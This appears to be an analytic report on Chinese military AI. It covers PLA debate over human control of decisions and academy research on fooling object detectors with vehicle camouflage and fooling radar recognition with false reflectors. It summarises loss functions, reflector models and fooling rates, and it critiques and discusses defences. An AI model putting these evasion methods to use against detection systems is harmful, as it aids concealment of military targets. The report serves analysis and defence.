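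There is some evidence that civilians do this work. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University study how American military AI affects strategic stability between China and the United States. They argue that the technology could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, escalate crises and start an arms race in which each side knows less about the other's weapons. They want China to promote international rules and also build up its own AI forces.

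The remaining possible explanation is that officers discuss the same questions in secret. Civilian articles of this kind don't rule this out, and open sources can't show whether it is true. Nuclear command is among the most sensitive subjects in any military, and a Chinese officer who knew how AI might affect it would have good reason not to publish. The RAND team adds that newspapers may leave out weaknesses that would embarrass the Party.

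Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, applies the same caution to *PLA Daily*. Everything published there has official approval, so its articles show what the PLA is willing to endorse in public, but not what officers privately believe. The PLA may also have noticed topics that the newspaper doesn't cover.

### Who makes the decision

The PLA has been more willing to commit itself publicly on loss of human control than on any other AI risk. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that give a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase reflects greater interest in AI, since the newspaper's coverage of the subject grew from 967 articles to 2,513. But the share of AI articles with such phrases also rose,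 from just under 5% to about 6%. His keyword counts measure how often a phrase appears, not how seriously the writer takes it.

The newspaper's authors generally accept some machine autonomy. They distinguish systems with a human *in the loop*, *on the loop* and *out of the loop*. In common usage, the first waits for a person's approval, the second acts unless a person stops it, and the third acts without either check. The authors would let commanders delegate limited tasks but want them to keep the power to step in.

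Liu Kui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, and Qin Fangfei wrote in *PLA Daily* on December 31, 2024 that AI models can't take responsibility for what they do, so their users must understand the models' limits and know who is accountable. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), apparently describing the same article, reported the further argument that AI lacks self-awareness and should support human judgment without replacing it.

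Other PLA authors expect the human role to shrink. Takagi describes a three-phase forecast in *PLA Daily* in which AI first answers commanders' questions about past wars, then writes entire operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominates battlefield decisions. Some authors think it could become better at these decisions than most commanders. The newspaper printed this forecast in the same year as assurances that humans would remain supreme.

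The disagreement was still visible in 2026. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026) describes two articles in *China Military Science*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, researchers from his university and NUDT proposed that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their own plans. The articles may differ partly in emphasis, but automated decisions would leave commanders less to do than recommendations would, and very little time to object.

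Lim also points out that Xi is removing experienced commanders while the PLA insists they are irreplaceable. Investigations in January 2026 removed the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. The only general left alongside Xi on the Central Military Commission is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will compensate for them. If Lim is right, the promise of human control will be tested first at headquarters.

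NUDT's strategists were discussing these questions before language models arrived. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu directed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy, and Long, mentioned above, was then a master's student. They wrote that the book's central question was whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. They also covered the laws of war, arms control and strategic stability. They recommended the book as a useful reference but noted that Scharre's viewpoint had limits. So at least one group at NUDT was reading Western work on the subjects that the RAND team later found missing from the technical journals.

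Shi Haiming has both promoted military AI and warned about it. In comments reported by China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, Shi predicted that AI would dominate the effort to make the PLA "smart" and would upgrade the whole military. The 2024 article with Pei and Huo is about the danger of an opponent's military AI. They argue that once a "hegemonic country" has large numbers of autonomous weapons, fewer things will deter it from intervening in regional conflicts. They don't name the country, but readers of *PLA Daily* would take it to be the United States. The passage that Wang and colleagues quote doesn't include a reason, but the usual one is that a government with such weapons risks fewer of its own soldiers' lives.

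The same reasoning would apply to China, whose government would also risk fewer lives if it could send machines to fight over Taiwan, but the quoted passage omits this. Ding and Jiang, the civilian scholars, likewise blame American weapons for instability and recommend more Chinese ones, so concern about an arms race can become a reason to build weapons faster.

AMS authors have contributed to the enthusiasm. In April 2025, three writers at the academy's Strategic Consultation Center published an article on unmanned forces in *PLA Daily*. Its title, as Wang and colleagues translate it, describes these forces moving from a "supporting role" on the battlefield to the "intelligent lead".

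*PLA Daily* has published both a warning about humanoid robots and a call for their faster military adoption. Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that in July 2025 *PLA Daily* carried an analysis of robot soldiers by three authors, whose affiliations it did not give. They warned that large-scale use could lead to indiscriminate killing and accidental deaths, and called for research on the ethical and legal problems. In August 2026, *PLA Daily* urged researchers to move the technology more quickly from laboratories to military training grounds. Baptista, who reported this for Reuters, reviewed more than 100 military procurement notices and found that the defence establishment was speeding up its research on humanoids and planning for their eventual use in war.

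Chinese diplomats talk about human control abroad. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, who led the Chinese delegation, presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration on responsible use.

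## What has the Academy of Military Sciences published on deceiving object detectors?

Engineers at the AMS's Defense Innovation Institute have published ways to mislead software that might inform decisions in war, mainly object detectors, which are programs that find things in an image and name them. *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack), by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), describes a paint pattern meant to hide a car from such programs. AAAI, a large AI conference, published the paper in its 2022 proceedings. Seven of the eight authors listed the institute as their employer. The first author, Donghua Wang, was at Zhejiang University, a civilian university in Hangzhou.

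### Painting the whole car

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image, whereas a classifier gives the whole image one label. The detector gives each box an *objectness* score, which is its confidence that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class it can recognize, such as car or person.

The simplest physical attack on a detector is a printed patch, but a patch on a car's left door can't be seen from the right. Donghua Wang's team covered the car's entire body with a single pattern, leaving out only the windows, tyres and lights. Of two earlier methods, DAS put its pattern on the roof, bonnet and doors, and CAMOU repeated a small pattern over the whole body.

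They worked on a 3D computer model of a car, which consists of a shape and a *texture*, the image wrapped around it. Ordinary graphics software can turn the model into a picture, but it can't show how changing the texture would change the detector's output. The team therefore used a *differentiable renderer*, which can pass the gradient from the detector's output back to the texture. Their method adjusts the texture gradually over thousands of views, unlike the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

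At each step the program tries to lower a total penalty:

L = αL_IoU + βL_obj + γL_cls + μL_smooth

The Greek letters are weights. L_IoU measures how well the detector's box fits the car, using *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes offset sideways by half their width share half a box and cover one and a half, so the value is one third. L_obj is the objectness score, and L_cls is the probability the detector gives to "car". Lowering these three makes the detector miss the car or call it something else. L_smooth adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and lowering it produces areas of even colour, which look more natural.

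### What happened in the simulator

The team reused the DAS paper's images, which came from CARLA, a simulator for research on self-driving cars. They used 12,500 for training and 3,000 for testing. They designed the pattern as a white-box attack on YOLO-V3, then tested whether it transferred to four detectors they had not used in designing it. This was a fairly easy test of transfer because all the detectors were public and had been trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. A secret military detector would probably have been trained on different images.

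The table shows the percentage of test images in which each detector still found the car correctly. Low numbers are good for the attacker.

| Camouflage | YOLO-V5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.07 | 86.04 | 81.54 | 89.24 |
| UPC | 82.41 | 76.94 | 74.58 | 81.97 |
| CAMOU | 74.01 | 69.64 | 73.81 | 76.44 |
| MeshAdv | 72.45 | 71.84 | 66.44 | 80.84 |
| DAS | 72.58 | 62.11 | 68.81 | 70.21 |
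| DAS, extended to the whole car | 60.52 | 51.43 | 49.93 | 52.07 |
| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 28.67 | 30.80 |

FCA cut correct detection by 52 to 60 percentage points, depending on the detector. None of the earlier methods, in their original published form, had brought YOLO-V5's correct detection rate below 72%.

For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues extended DAS to cover the whole car, which took it from 72.58% to 60.52% on YOLO-V5. This suggests that full coverage, the feature in their method's name, accounts for less than a third of the method's gain over DAS on that detector. The other 28 points must come from other differences between the methods, and the team gives most of the credit to its penalty.

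The team also tested parts of the penalty separately, this time measuring success by how often the detector missed a car it had previously found. With the box term alone, the attack succeeded 91% of the time against YOLO-V5 but only 56% against Faster R-CNN. With all the terms, the rates were 88% and 72%. Requiring smoothness lowered each rate by only about one point.

These success rates are inconsistent with the table. If YOLO-V5 had lost 88% of the cars it used to find, it could have found the car in at most about 19% of the test images, but the figure in the table is 32%. The two sets of tests presumably used different images or counting rules, so the success rates are useful for little beyond comparing the terms with one another.

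### A toy car and a shiny one

Citing limited funds, the team tested the pattern on a toy car instead of painting a real one. They printed it on an office laser printer, stuck it on the toy and took 144 pictures with a phone, from eight directions and three distances in three settings. Faster R-CNN found the plain toy in 88.89% of the pictures and the camouflaged one in 24.31%. Mask R-CNN's detection rate fell from 96.53% to 29.17%, and SSD's from 78.47% to 29.17%.

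YOLO-V5 did much better, finding the plain toy in every picture and the camouflaged one in 65.28% of them. Its performance had fallen the most of the four detectors in the simulator but fell the least with the toy, so the simulation was a poor guide even to which detector would best resist the camouflage.

Two years later, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues challenged the simulated result itself in *ACTIVE* (2023). Most of them worked at Pusan National University in South Korea. Two came from the Agency for Defense Development, the country's military research agency, which also helped fund the project.

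The Korean team criticizes how the FCA team made its pictures. The FCA team drew the street with CARLA, which runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, then drew the painted car with the simpler differentiable renderer and pasted it into the street. The Korean team instead put FCA's pattern on the car inside Unreal Engine 4, so that the same software drew the car and its surroundings, with shadows and reflections. In one of their examples, the detector easily found a car that it had missed in the pasted version.

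They measured the difference on YOLO-V3, the detector FCA had targeted. They used average precision, which accounts for both missed cars and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 99.57 on unpainted cars. With FCA's pattern, it scored 52.05 in the pasted pictures and 92.28 in the fully rendered ones, so the pattern lost most of its effect under full rendering.

Suryanto and colleagues found that reflected light mostly covered the pattern. FCA's renderer could not draw such reflections, so its designers could not adjust the pattern to survive them. FCA's figure of 32.07% therefore depended on both the pattern and the renderer. Such a simulated result supports a claim about real vehicles only to the extent that the simulation includes the conditions that will spoil the pattern outdoors.

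A larger test, with more camera positions, was still less kind to FCA. The scores are again average precision.

| Paint | YOLO-V3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.67 | 92.20 | 87.84 | 94.30 |
| FCA | 76.92 | 76.35 | 74.09 | 80.27 |
| Random pattern | 70.01 | 79.01 | 74.41 | 69.09 |
| Simple camouflage | 60.26 | 59.48 | 58.71 | 67.21 |
| ACTIVE | 19.52 | 33.56 | 41.70 | 45.08 |

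A random pattern did about as well as FCA on Faster R-CNN and clearly better on YOLO-V3 and Mask R-CNN. Simple camouflage, which involved no attack on a neural network, beat FCA on all four detectors.

The Korean researchers were promoting a rival method and chose the test conditions, including a car with a metallic finish. The paper on the toy reflects light less sharply than car paint, which may be why FCA worked better in the phone pictures. Military vehicles usually have matt paint, so an army truck might resemble the toy more than the shiny car, but neither team tested one. To test their own pattern outdoors, Suryanto and colleagues used two 3D-printed Teslas at one-tenth scale. The pattern cut YOLO-V3's score from 90.83 to 8.75, but the score of YOLOv7, a newer detector, fell only from 95.00 to 48.75.

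### Hiding from people as well

A car hidden from detectors is still an easy target for a soldier who can see it. In *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, a paper led from the Defense Innovation Institute, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to hide a simulated person from both detectors and human observers. They used snow, forest and desert scenes, which they described as common in "real military applications". This is a more direct reference to military use than anything in the FCA paper, which mentions surveillance in daily life.

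Their method first matches the figure's colours to the background, as a camouflage designer would. It then alters all or part of that pattern to mislead the detector, with a penalty for colours that differ too much from those chosen in the first step.

| Scene | Found with no camouflage | Colour matching only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100% | 72.6% | 25.4% |
| Forest | 100% | 68.8% | 23.8% |
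| Desert | 100% | 29.8% | 10.0% |

These results are for YOLO-V3, which the team had full access to. The complete method was much weaker against Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used in the design. In the desert, Faster R-CNN still detected the person 77.4% of the time.

In the desert column, matching the sand hid the person from YOLO-V3 in 70% of images before any attempt to attack the detector. Ordinary camouflage also did well in the Korean test, so an adversarial pattern should be credited only with what it adds beyond that.

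Sun and colleagues measured how visible the figure was to people by calculating the average squared difference between it and its background, without asking anyone to look for it. By that measure, the second stage did harm the camouflage, although they write that it did not. In the desert, the difference rose from 118 to 525, still well below the 1,377 for the figure without camouflage.

They also tried a version that changes with the background, an idea they took from a colour-changing robot. It blended in slightly better and usually fooled the detector slightly less often. Another experiment tested how much of the body the second stage needs to repaint. The 3D person has 1,840 small surfaces. In one comparison, repainting 800 chosen by a search for the most useful ones had a higher success rate (67.2%) than repainting 1,600 chosen at random (65.1%).

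### A survey that doubts toy cars

The institute's researchers knew their evidence was limited. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), much the same team reviewed 69 papers, including its own FCA. The team criticized the practice of testing camouflage on small model cars as "far away from a realistic attack on the vehicle". Most experiments also used photographs of a stationary object taken from fixed positions, whereas a real vehicle moves through the camera's view and appears to change size.

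In a short passage on drones, the survey notes growing military interest in deceiving aerial surveillance, against which the usual protection is a camouflage net. It describes experiments in which a patch covering only part of the target misled a detector. One group designed patches for the roofs of moving cars and different ones that could lie on the ground around parked cars.

It mostly called for better attacks: patterns that work on unknown detectors, patterns that still work in shadow or under partial cover, and patterns that people don't notice. It also proposed a common simulator test so that teams could compare results under identical weather and light. It presented defence mainly as a reason to study attacks and as one possible use of the resulting patterns, in adversarial training.

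### Sunlight and graffiti

Two later papers pursued the survey's aim of less conspicuous attacks. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a mirror to reflect a coloured shape of light onto the target. The attacker doesn't have to touch the object and can stop at any moment. Earlier attacks with projectors and lasers had worked poorly in daylight, but this one uses sunlight.

RFLA attacks classifiers and programs that read traffic signs, so its results don't show whether reflected light would hide a vehicle from a detector. In digital tests, where a program drew the shape onto the image, the best version fooled six classifiers more than 99% of the time, but the shape could be nearly as wide as the picture and so could cover much of it. Images that the team made to fool one classifier fooled the other five only 44% to 64% of the time.

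For the physical test, the researchers printed six images on paper, lit each with eight colours from their optical set-up, and photographed them from two metres away. This gave them 48 photographs per light source. The attack worked in 39 of the 48 with sunlight and 42 of the 48 with a torch. Wang and colleagues expect the method to fail in fog and rain.

The newest of these papers, *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), returns to vehicles and replaces the strange colours of FCA with an arrangement of round stickers meant to look like graffiti. The attack is black-box, but finding a good arrangement requires a great many outputs from the detector, which an enemy is unlikely to provide.

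The headline result, an average fall in correct detection of 74.29 points across four detectors, came from using adversarial patches from earlier research as the stickers. The average fall was about 57 points with ordinary cartoons and about 47 with pictures of animals. The team also extended the method to warplanes.

These first tests used a simple renderer to draw the vehicle, and FCA's old pattern did well in them, with the best result of any texture against Mask R-CNN. The researchers then built the kind of common test that their survey had called for. In Unreal Engine, a camera circles the vehicle and records a ten-second video, which yields 300 images. In this test their best stickers produced an average fall of 30.83 points, compared with 74.29 in the first tests. The institute's own figures thus show the same weakness that Suryanto and colleagues had found in FCA.

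The new simulation tool makes comparisons fairer, but it also replaced physical tests that used a printer and a toy car. Wang and colleagues say they treat the simulated attack as the physical one. After three years of work, the team had a better simulation but no results from a full-size vehicle.

### Did the group turn to defence?

None of these five papers builds a defence and tests it. Each presents attacks as a way to expose risks, and Wang and colleagues write in *RFLA* that they hope to encourage others to develop countermeasures. That paper also cites two further attack methods by members of the team. No defence paper by the group from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, nor has a newer attack of this kind, though either would be easy to miss, given the institute's several English names. (Whether the PLA wants these attacks for use or for practice in protecting itself is a separate matter,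 which the choice of topics alone can't settle.)

The FCA experiments suggest that defenders could benefit from running several detectors together. Depending on the detector, the attack failed to hide the car in 17% to 29% of the training images. At least one of the four detectors found the car in 41% of the images, but all four found it in almost none. A defender who ran all four and acted on any single alarm would therefore have found the car more often than with the best detector alone, but would also have had more false alarms. Wang and colleagues instead used the failures to retrain the pattern, which raised its success against YOLO-V5 by about two points and slightly lowered it against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

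Other researchers have worked on defences directly. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, name adversarial training and *randomized smoothing* as the two promising directions. In randomized smoothing, a classifier looks at many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most frequent answer wins. Its attraction is a mathematical guarantee. If p₁ is the probability of the winning answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

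R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the noise strength, R is a straight-line (l₂) distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

A coat of paint changes an image far more than that. Suppose a car fills 100 by 100 pixels and new paint changes the brightness of each by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the two images is 0.3 × √10,000 = 30, almost 50 times the guaranteed limit. The guarantee therefore covers faint digital changes but not camouflage of this kind.

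Defences designed for patches have a similar difficulty. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) separates certified defences, which come with a proof, from empirical ones. Certified defences rely on strict assumptions about the attack, including the size and number of patches, which a pattern over a whole car would break. Empirical defences try to locate and remove the patch, use knowledge of what patches usually look like, or use generative models. They can also fail against coverings larger than a patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes an outfit that defeated several defences in the physical world.

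In *RFLA*, Wang and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of data in one system as a remedy. If a vehicle's paint fools an ordinary camera, for example, a thermal camera may still detect the heat of its engine. But the institute's survey describes a board of small light bulbs and a suit containing aerogel, an insulating material, that each hid people from thermal detectors in some tests. Engineers at NUDT have also been studying how to deceive radar.

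## How does NUDT study the deception of radar target recognition?

Engineers at NUDT's College of Electronic Science and Technology have studied disguising vehicles with a few small reflectors that add false echoes to a vehicle's radar image. They chose reflectors because ordinary paint does little against radar, which measures how strongly an object reflects microwaves, whatever its colour. In simulations, three reflectors made recognition software misidentify most of the vehicles it had previously identified correctly. Nobody has yet published a test with real reflectors and a real radar.

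### Pictures made of echoes

*Synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) is radar carried by a moving aircraft or satellite. It sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes from successive positions, which makes the image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. In the image, metal corners and edges look bright, smooth surfaces that deflect the pulses away look dark, and each vehicle casts a shadow where the pulses could not reach. Interference between echoes covers the image in a grainy pattern called *speckle*. People find these images hard to read, so a military with many of them needs software to recognise the targets.

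Pixel changes can also fool this software, but an army cannot edit the enemy's radar images or photographs. It controls only the tank it wants to hide and the ground around it.

Working backwards from a pixel pattern to something an army could build is also hard. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan et al., 2024), a paper from the civilian Central South University, explains that each radar pixel records the combined energy of many echoes, so changing a pixel doesn't correspond to any particular change on the ground. A real reflector appears as a bright spot with faint streaks beside it, in a shape that depends on the radar, and the patterns that pixel attacks produce look nothing like this.

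The attacker does have one advantage with radar, which is that changes are easier to hide. Changes to a photograph have to be faint to escape notice, but few people could spot an extra bright point in a radar image.

### Seven numbers for each reflector

Peng and colleagues limited their 2022 attack to changes that follow a physical model of reflection. They describe each false echo with the *attributed scattering centre model*, an established formula that represents a complicated object as a handful of simple reflecting points and edges. For one reflector, the echo at radar frequency f and viewing angle φ is

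E(f, φ) = A × (jf/f_c)^α × exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] × sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)] × exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

A is the strength of the echo. The exponent α depends on the reflector's shape and sets how the echo changes with frequency around the radar's centre frequency, f_c. For three plates that meet in a corner, α is 1, and for a sphere it is 0. The formula includes the reflector's position, (x, y), because a more distant reflector returns its echo later. The speed of light is c, and j, the square root of −1, lets the formula represent the wave's timing as well as its strength.

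L and φ₀ are the length and orientation of a long reflector, such as a pipe. The function sinc(u) is sin(u)/u, which is largest when u is zero. A long reflector's echo is therefore strongest when the radar beam hits it side-on, and fades as the angle changes. For a small reflector, L is zero and γ sets how the echo varies with the angle.

Each reflector thus has seven adjustable numbers, and three reflectors have 21. A pixel attack on the smallest images in the study could adjust 7,744 numbers.

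The program calculates the echoes, turns them into an image as a radar would, and adds the result to the picture of the vehicle. It then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers to increase the classifier's error. It starts from 100 random guesses, with the reflectors placed on the vehicle or in its shadow, and makes up to 90 rounds of changes. It sometimes keeps a change that didn't help, to avoid getting stuck. No reflector may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

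### How often three reflectors worked

The team tested the attack on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced in the 1990s. The images show ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Peng and colleagues trained eight neural networks on MSTAR and attacked 1,000 images that all eight had classified correctly.

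| Reflectors | Average fooling rate | Most resistant network | Least resistant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 87.2% | 74.8% | 93.0% |

These results are white-box, and the team designed a new set of reflectors for every image. When the team designed three reflectors for one network and tested them on the other networks, the average fooling rate was only 25.7%.

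Brightness made a large difference. Radar software usually rescales an image so that its brightest point has the value 1. A reflector brighter than the vehicle therefore dims everything else in the image. In a smaller test with one reflector, the average fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 69.0% when the team let the reflector exceed the vehicle's brightest point by only half a decibel.

They also compared the method with attacks that alter pixels, most of which made a similar amount of total change. One was PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Another was the group's own *speckle variant attack*, also from 2022, which manipulates the speckle pattern to find changes that will fool models the attacker can't see. The table gives average fooling rates for changes equal in size to those from three reflectors.

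| Attack | Unfiltered image | After Gaussian blur | After median filter | On networks it was not designed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reflectors | 87.2% | 70.4% | 62.7% | 25.7% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Speckle variant | 85.6% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 38.3% |

Routine filtering removed most of the effect of PGD. The speckle attack survived filtering better than the reflectors did, and it transferred better. But the reflectors describe an object that somebody might build, whereas the speckle attack is a pattern of pixels.

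### A defence that works against one kind of attack

Peng and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. They retrained AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, on images with three false reflectors added, and trained another copy on PGD examples for comparison. The table shows the percentage of images each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Normal training | Trained on reflectors | Trained on PGD |
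|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two reflectors | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training the network on images with reflectors raised its accuracy on such images by an average of 41 percentage points. (The paper's figure is "above 40%", which could be mistaken for a relative gain.) Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one point. The retrained network still misclassified more than half of the images with three reflectors.

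Training networks on PGD, a standard pixel attack, gave them almost no protection against reflectors. This is the most useful finding for anyone who buys or tests such a system, because a supplier could truthfully report that a network is highly accurate under such an attack even though three reflectors would fool it nine times out of ten.

Training on reflectors made the network much weaker against pixel attacks. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 41.9% to 13.4% (bottom row). An army more worried about reflectors than edited files might accept that, but the team tested only one network and did not report a version trained on both kinds of attack.

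### What the simulation leaves out

The experiments used real radar images of the vehicles but simulated the reflectors. Peng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they planned to test the method in the real world.

Three years later, no one had published such a test, according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study from Adelaide University in Australia. The researchers reviewed the attacks on radar recognition that papers call physical and found that all of them had been simulated. They also object that NUDT's method may place reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, which the pulse doesn't reach, so a reflector there would return no echo.

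NUDT's own results strengthen this objection. Peng and colleagues found that their reflectors worked best mainly in the areas in shadow, along with the sides of the vehicle. Some of the fooling rate therefore probably comes from reflectors that a radar could not have seen. The paper doesn't report the rate without those reflectors.

False echoes on the vehicle itself pose another difficulty. The program adds their brightness to the brightness already in the image, and the paper's justification is that radar signals add up in the same way. This holds only when the data include the timing of the waves, and the classifiers' images contained only brightness. Two real echoes of equal strength can double each other or cancel out, depending on their timing. At MSTAR's frequency of 9.6 gigahertz the wavelength is about 3.1 centimetres, so moving a reflector 0.8 centimetres towards the radar can turn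 doubling into cancellation. A soldier attaching reflectors to a tank could hardly be that precise, and the radar's path would have to be known just as exactly.

The attacker would also have to know where the radar will be. Each NUDT solution fits one image from one direction, but a real aircraft may approach from anywhere. Lemeire and colleagues looked for a single arrangement that worked from many directions. They modelled corner reflectors made of three metal plates. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so it takes four to cover every direction. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, their simulated attack fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time. NUDT had reported 91.9% on the same type of network with three reflectors tailored to each image. The two tests differ in other ways too, but some drop would be expected when the attacker doesn't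 know the radar's direction.

Cui and colleagues call attacks like NUDT's "pseudo physics" because the attacks start from a single still image and don't model how the false echoes change as the target moves. Their alternative changes how strongly each part of the vehicle's surface reflects radar, as a special coating might. They, too, tested it in a simulator.

### Attacking without the enemy's data

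Even a buildable reflector has to fool a classifier the attacker has never seen. In most earlier studies, the attacker's stand-in model was trained on the same images as the target model, which is unrealistic because armies guard their radar data closely. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng et al., 2024) removed this advantage. ATR means automatic target recognition. The paper's first two authors, Bowen Peng and Bo Peng, also led the 2022 paper.

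Their attacker knows its own vehicles well enough to simulate radar images of them, and can work out the enemy radar's frequency and viewing angle from intercepted signals and other intelligence. It trains a substitute network on the simulated images, designs attacks against that network, and tries them on networks trained on real images. The team used SAMPLE, another US Air Force dataset, which pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicles with simulated versions.

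PGD fooled eleven target networks an average of 51.9% of the time when the stand-in was trained on real images, but only 25.0% when it was trained on simulated ones. The team then adjusted the stand-in, including two settings of its structure, so that its gradients pointed in similar directions for a simulated image and a copy with random noise added. The reasoning was that an attack that relies on fine details of the simulation won't work on real data. These changes raised the rate to 47.4%, nearly as high as with real training images.

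The adjusted stand-in was worse at recognising vehicles. Its accuracy on real images averaged 46.8% across five repetitions, compared with 66.5% before the adjustment. The model that helps an attacker most need not be good at recognising vehicles, so an engineer who chooses a stand-in based on its accuracy may underestimate the danger.

The 47.4% figure is for pixel changes of up to about 6% of the brightness range, which can't be physically applied to a tank. Peng and colleagues ran a smaller test of the reflectors, with 100 images and four target networks. Three reflectors succeeded 26.25% of the time when designed on the ordinary stand-in and 35.25% of the time when designed on the adjusted one. Both rates are far below the 87.2% of the white-box tests. This test is the closest NUDT's published work comes to a realistic estimate of the reflector attack, but it still leaves out the viewing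 angle and the shadow problem.

The target networks had also been trained on the real images that the team attacked, because the dataset was too small to set any aside. All but one recognised every unaltered image, but this is little evidence of how well they would recognise new images, attacked or not.

### Larger datasets and a different kind of robustness

By 2024 the wider NUDT radar group was trying to solve the shortage of data. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a *foundation model* for radar, a large network that first learns general features and can then be adapted to many tasks. They worked with a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and combined 14 public datasets into one with about 180,000 images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets.

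The model learns without labels by predicting hidden parts of an image, which forces it to learn what targets usually look like. It predicts outlines and changes in brightness rather than exact pixels, which speckle would make unreliable. Li and colleagues released the model publicly, which helps other researchers but could also give an attacker a ready-made stand-in for any system built on it. No published test has shown how well attacks developed on the model would transfer to such systems.

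Li and colleagues report good results for "robustness", but they use the word differently from Peng and colleagues. Li's tests changed the viewing angle or the version of the vehicle, and did not include attempts to deceive the model.

The group's next project was a replacement for MSTAR. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies in the field still use the old American dataset, on which networks now reach almost 99% accuracy. They attribute much of that accuracy to the dataset's ideal conditions. Each vehicle is centred in the image on open grass, and the vehicle and its background are correlated, so a network may partly be recognising the background. *SAR-GTR* (2025), a paper on another recognition method, also describes MSTAR as too small and too idealised to test current methods.

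For the new dataset, NUDT hired a Beijing company to fly radar-equipped drones over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil. Eight people spent six months collecting the data. Most flights took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m.

Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, compared with 14,557 in MSTAR. This total overstates the dataset's size because it includes each view in two map projections and four *polarisations* (combinations of the directions in which the radar wave vibrates when sent and received). The paper's breakdown gives about 24,000 separate views. The main advance is the variety of vehicles, places and angles.

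That variety changed the results when Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition methods, first on images similar to the training images, then on images that differed from them in one condition.

| Changed condition | Best accuracy of any method | Accuracy of SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Steeper view from above | 43.1% | 39.9% |
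| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Seen from a different side | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The foundation model performed best when the radar itself changed, but it failed in new surroundings. In woodland it identified 2.7% of vehicles correctly, about the same as random guessing among the 40 types. The best method there, another NUDT network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its background, identified 27.6%.

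### Did the early findings hold?

The high accuracy on MSTAR did not carry over to harder conditions. It is unknown whether the fooling rates do, because the ATRNet-STAR benchmark includes no adversarial attacks and no later paper appears to repeat the 2022 attack on the new data.

Only an experiment can show whether networks trained on varied backgrounds are easier or harder to fool. They could be harder to fool if they depend less on the shortcuts in MSTAR. But they also have to tell 40 types apart instead of ten, many of them similar cars, so a small false echo may be enough to make them mistake one for another.

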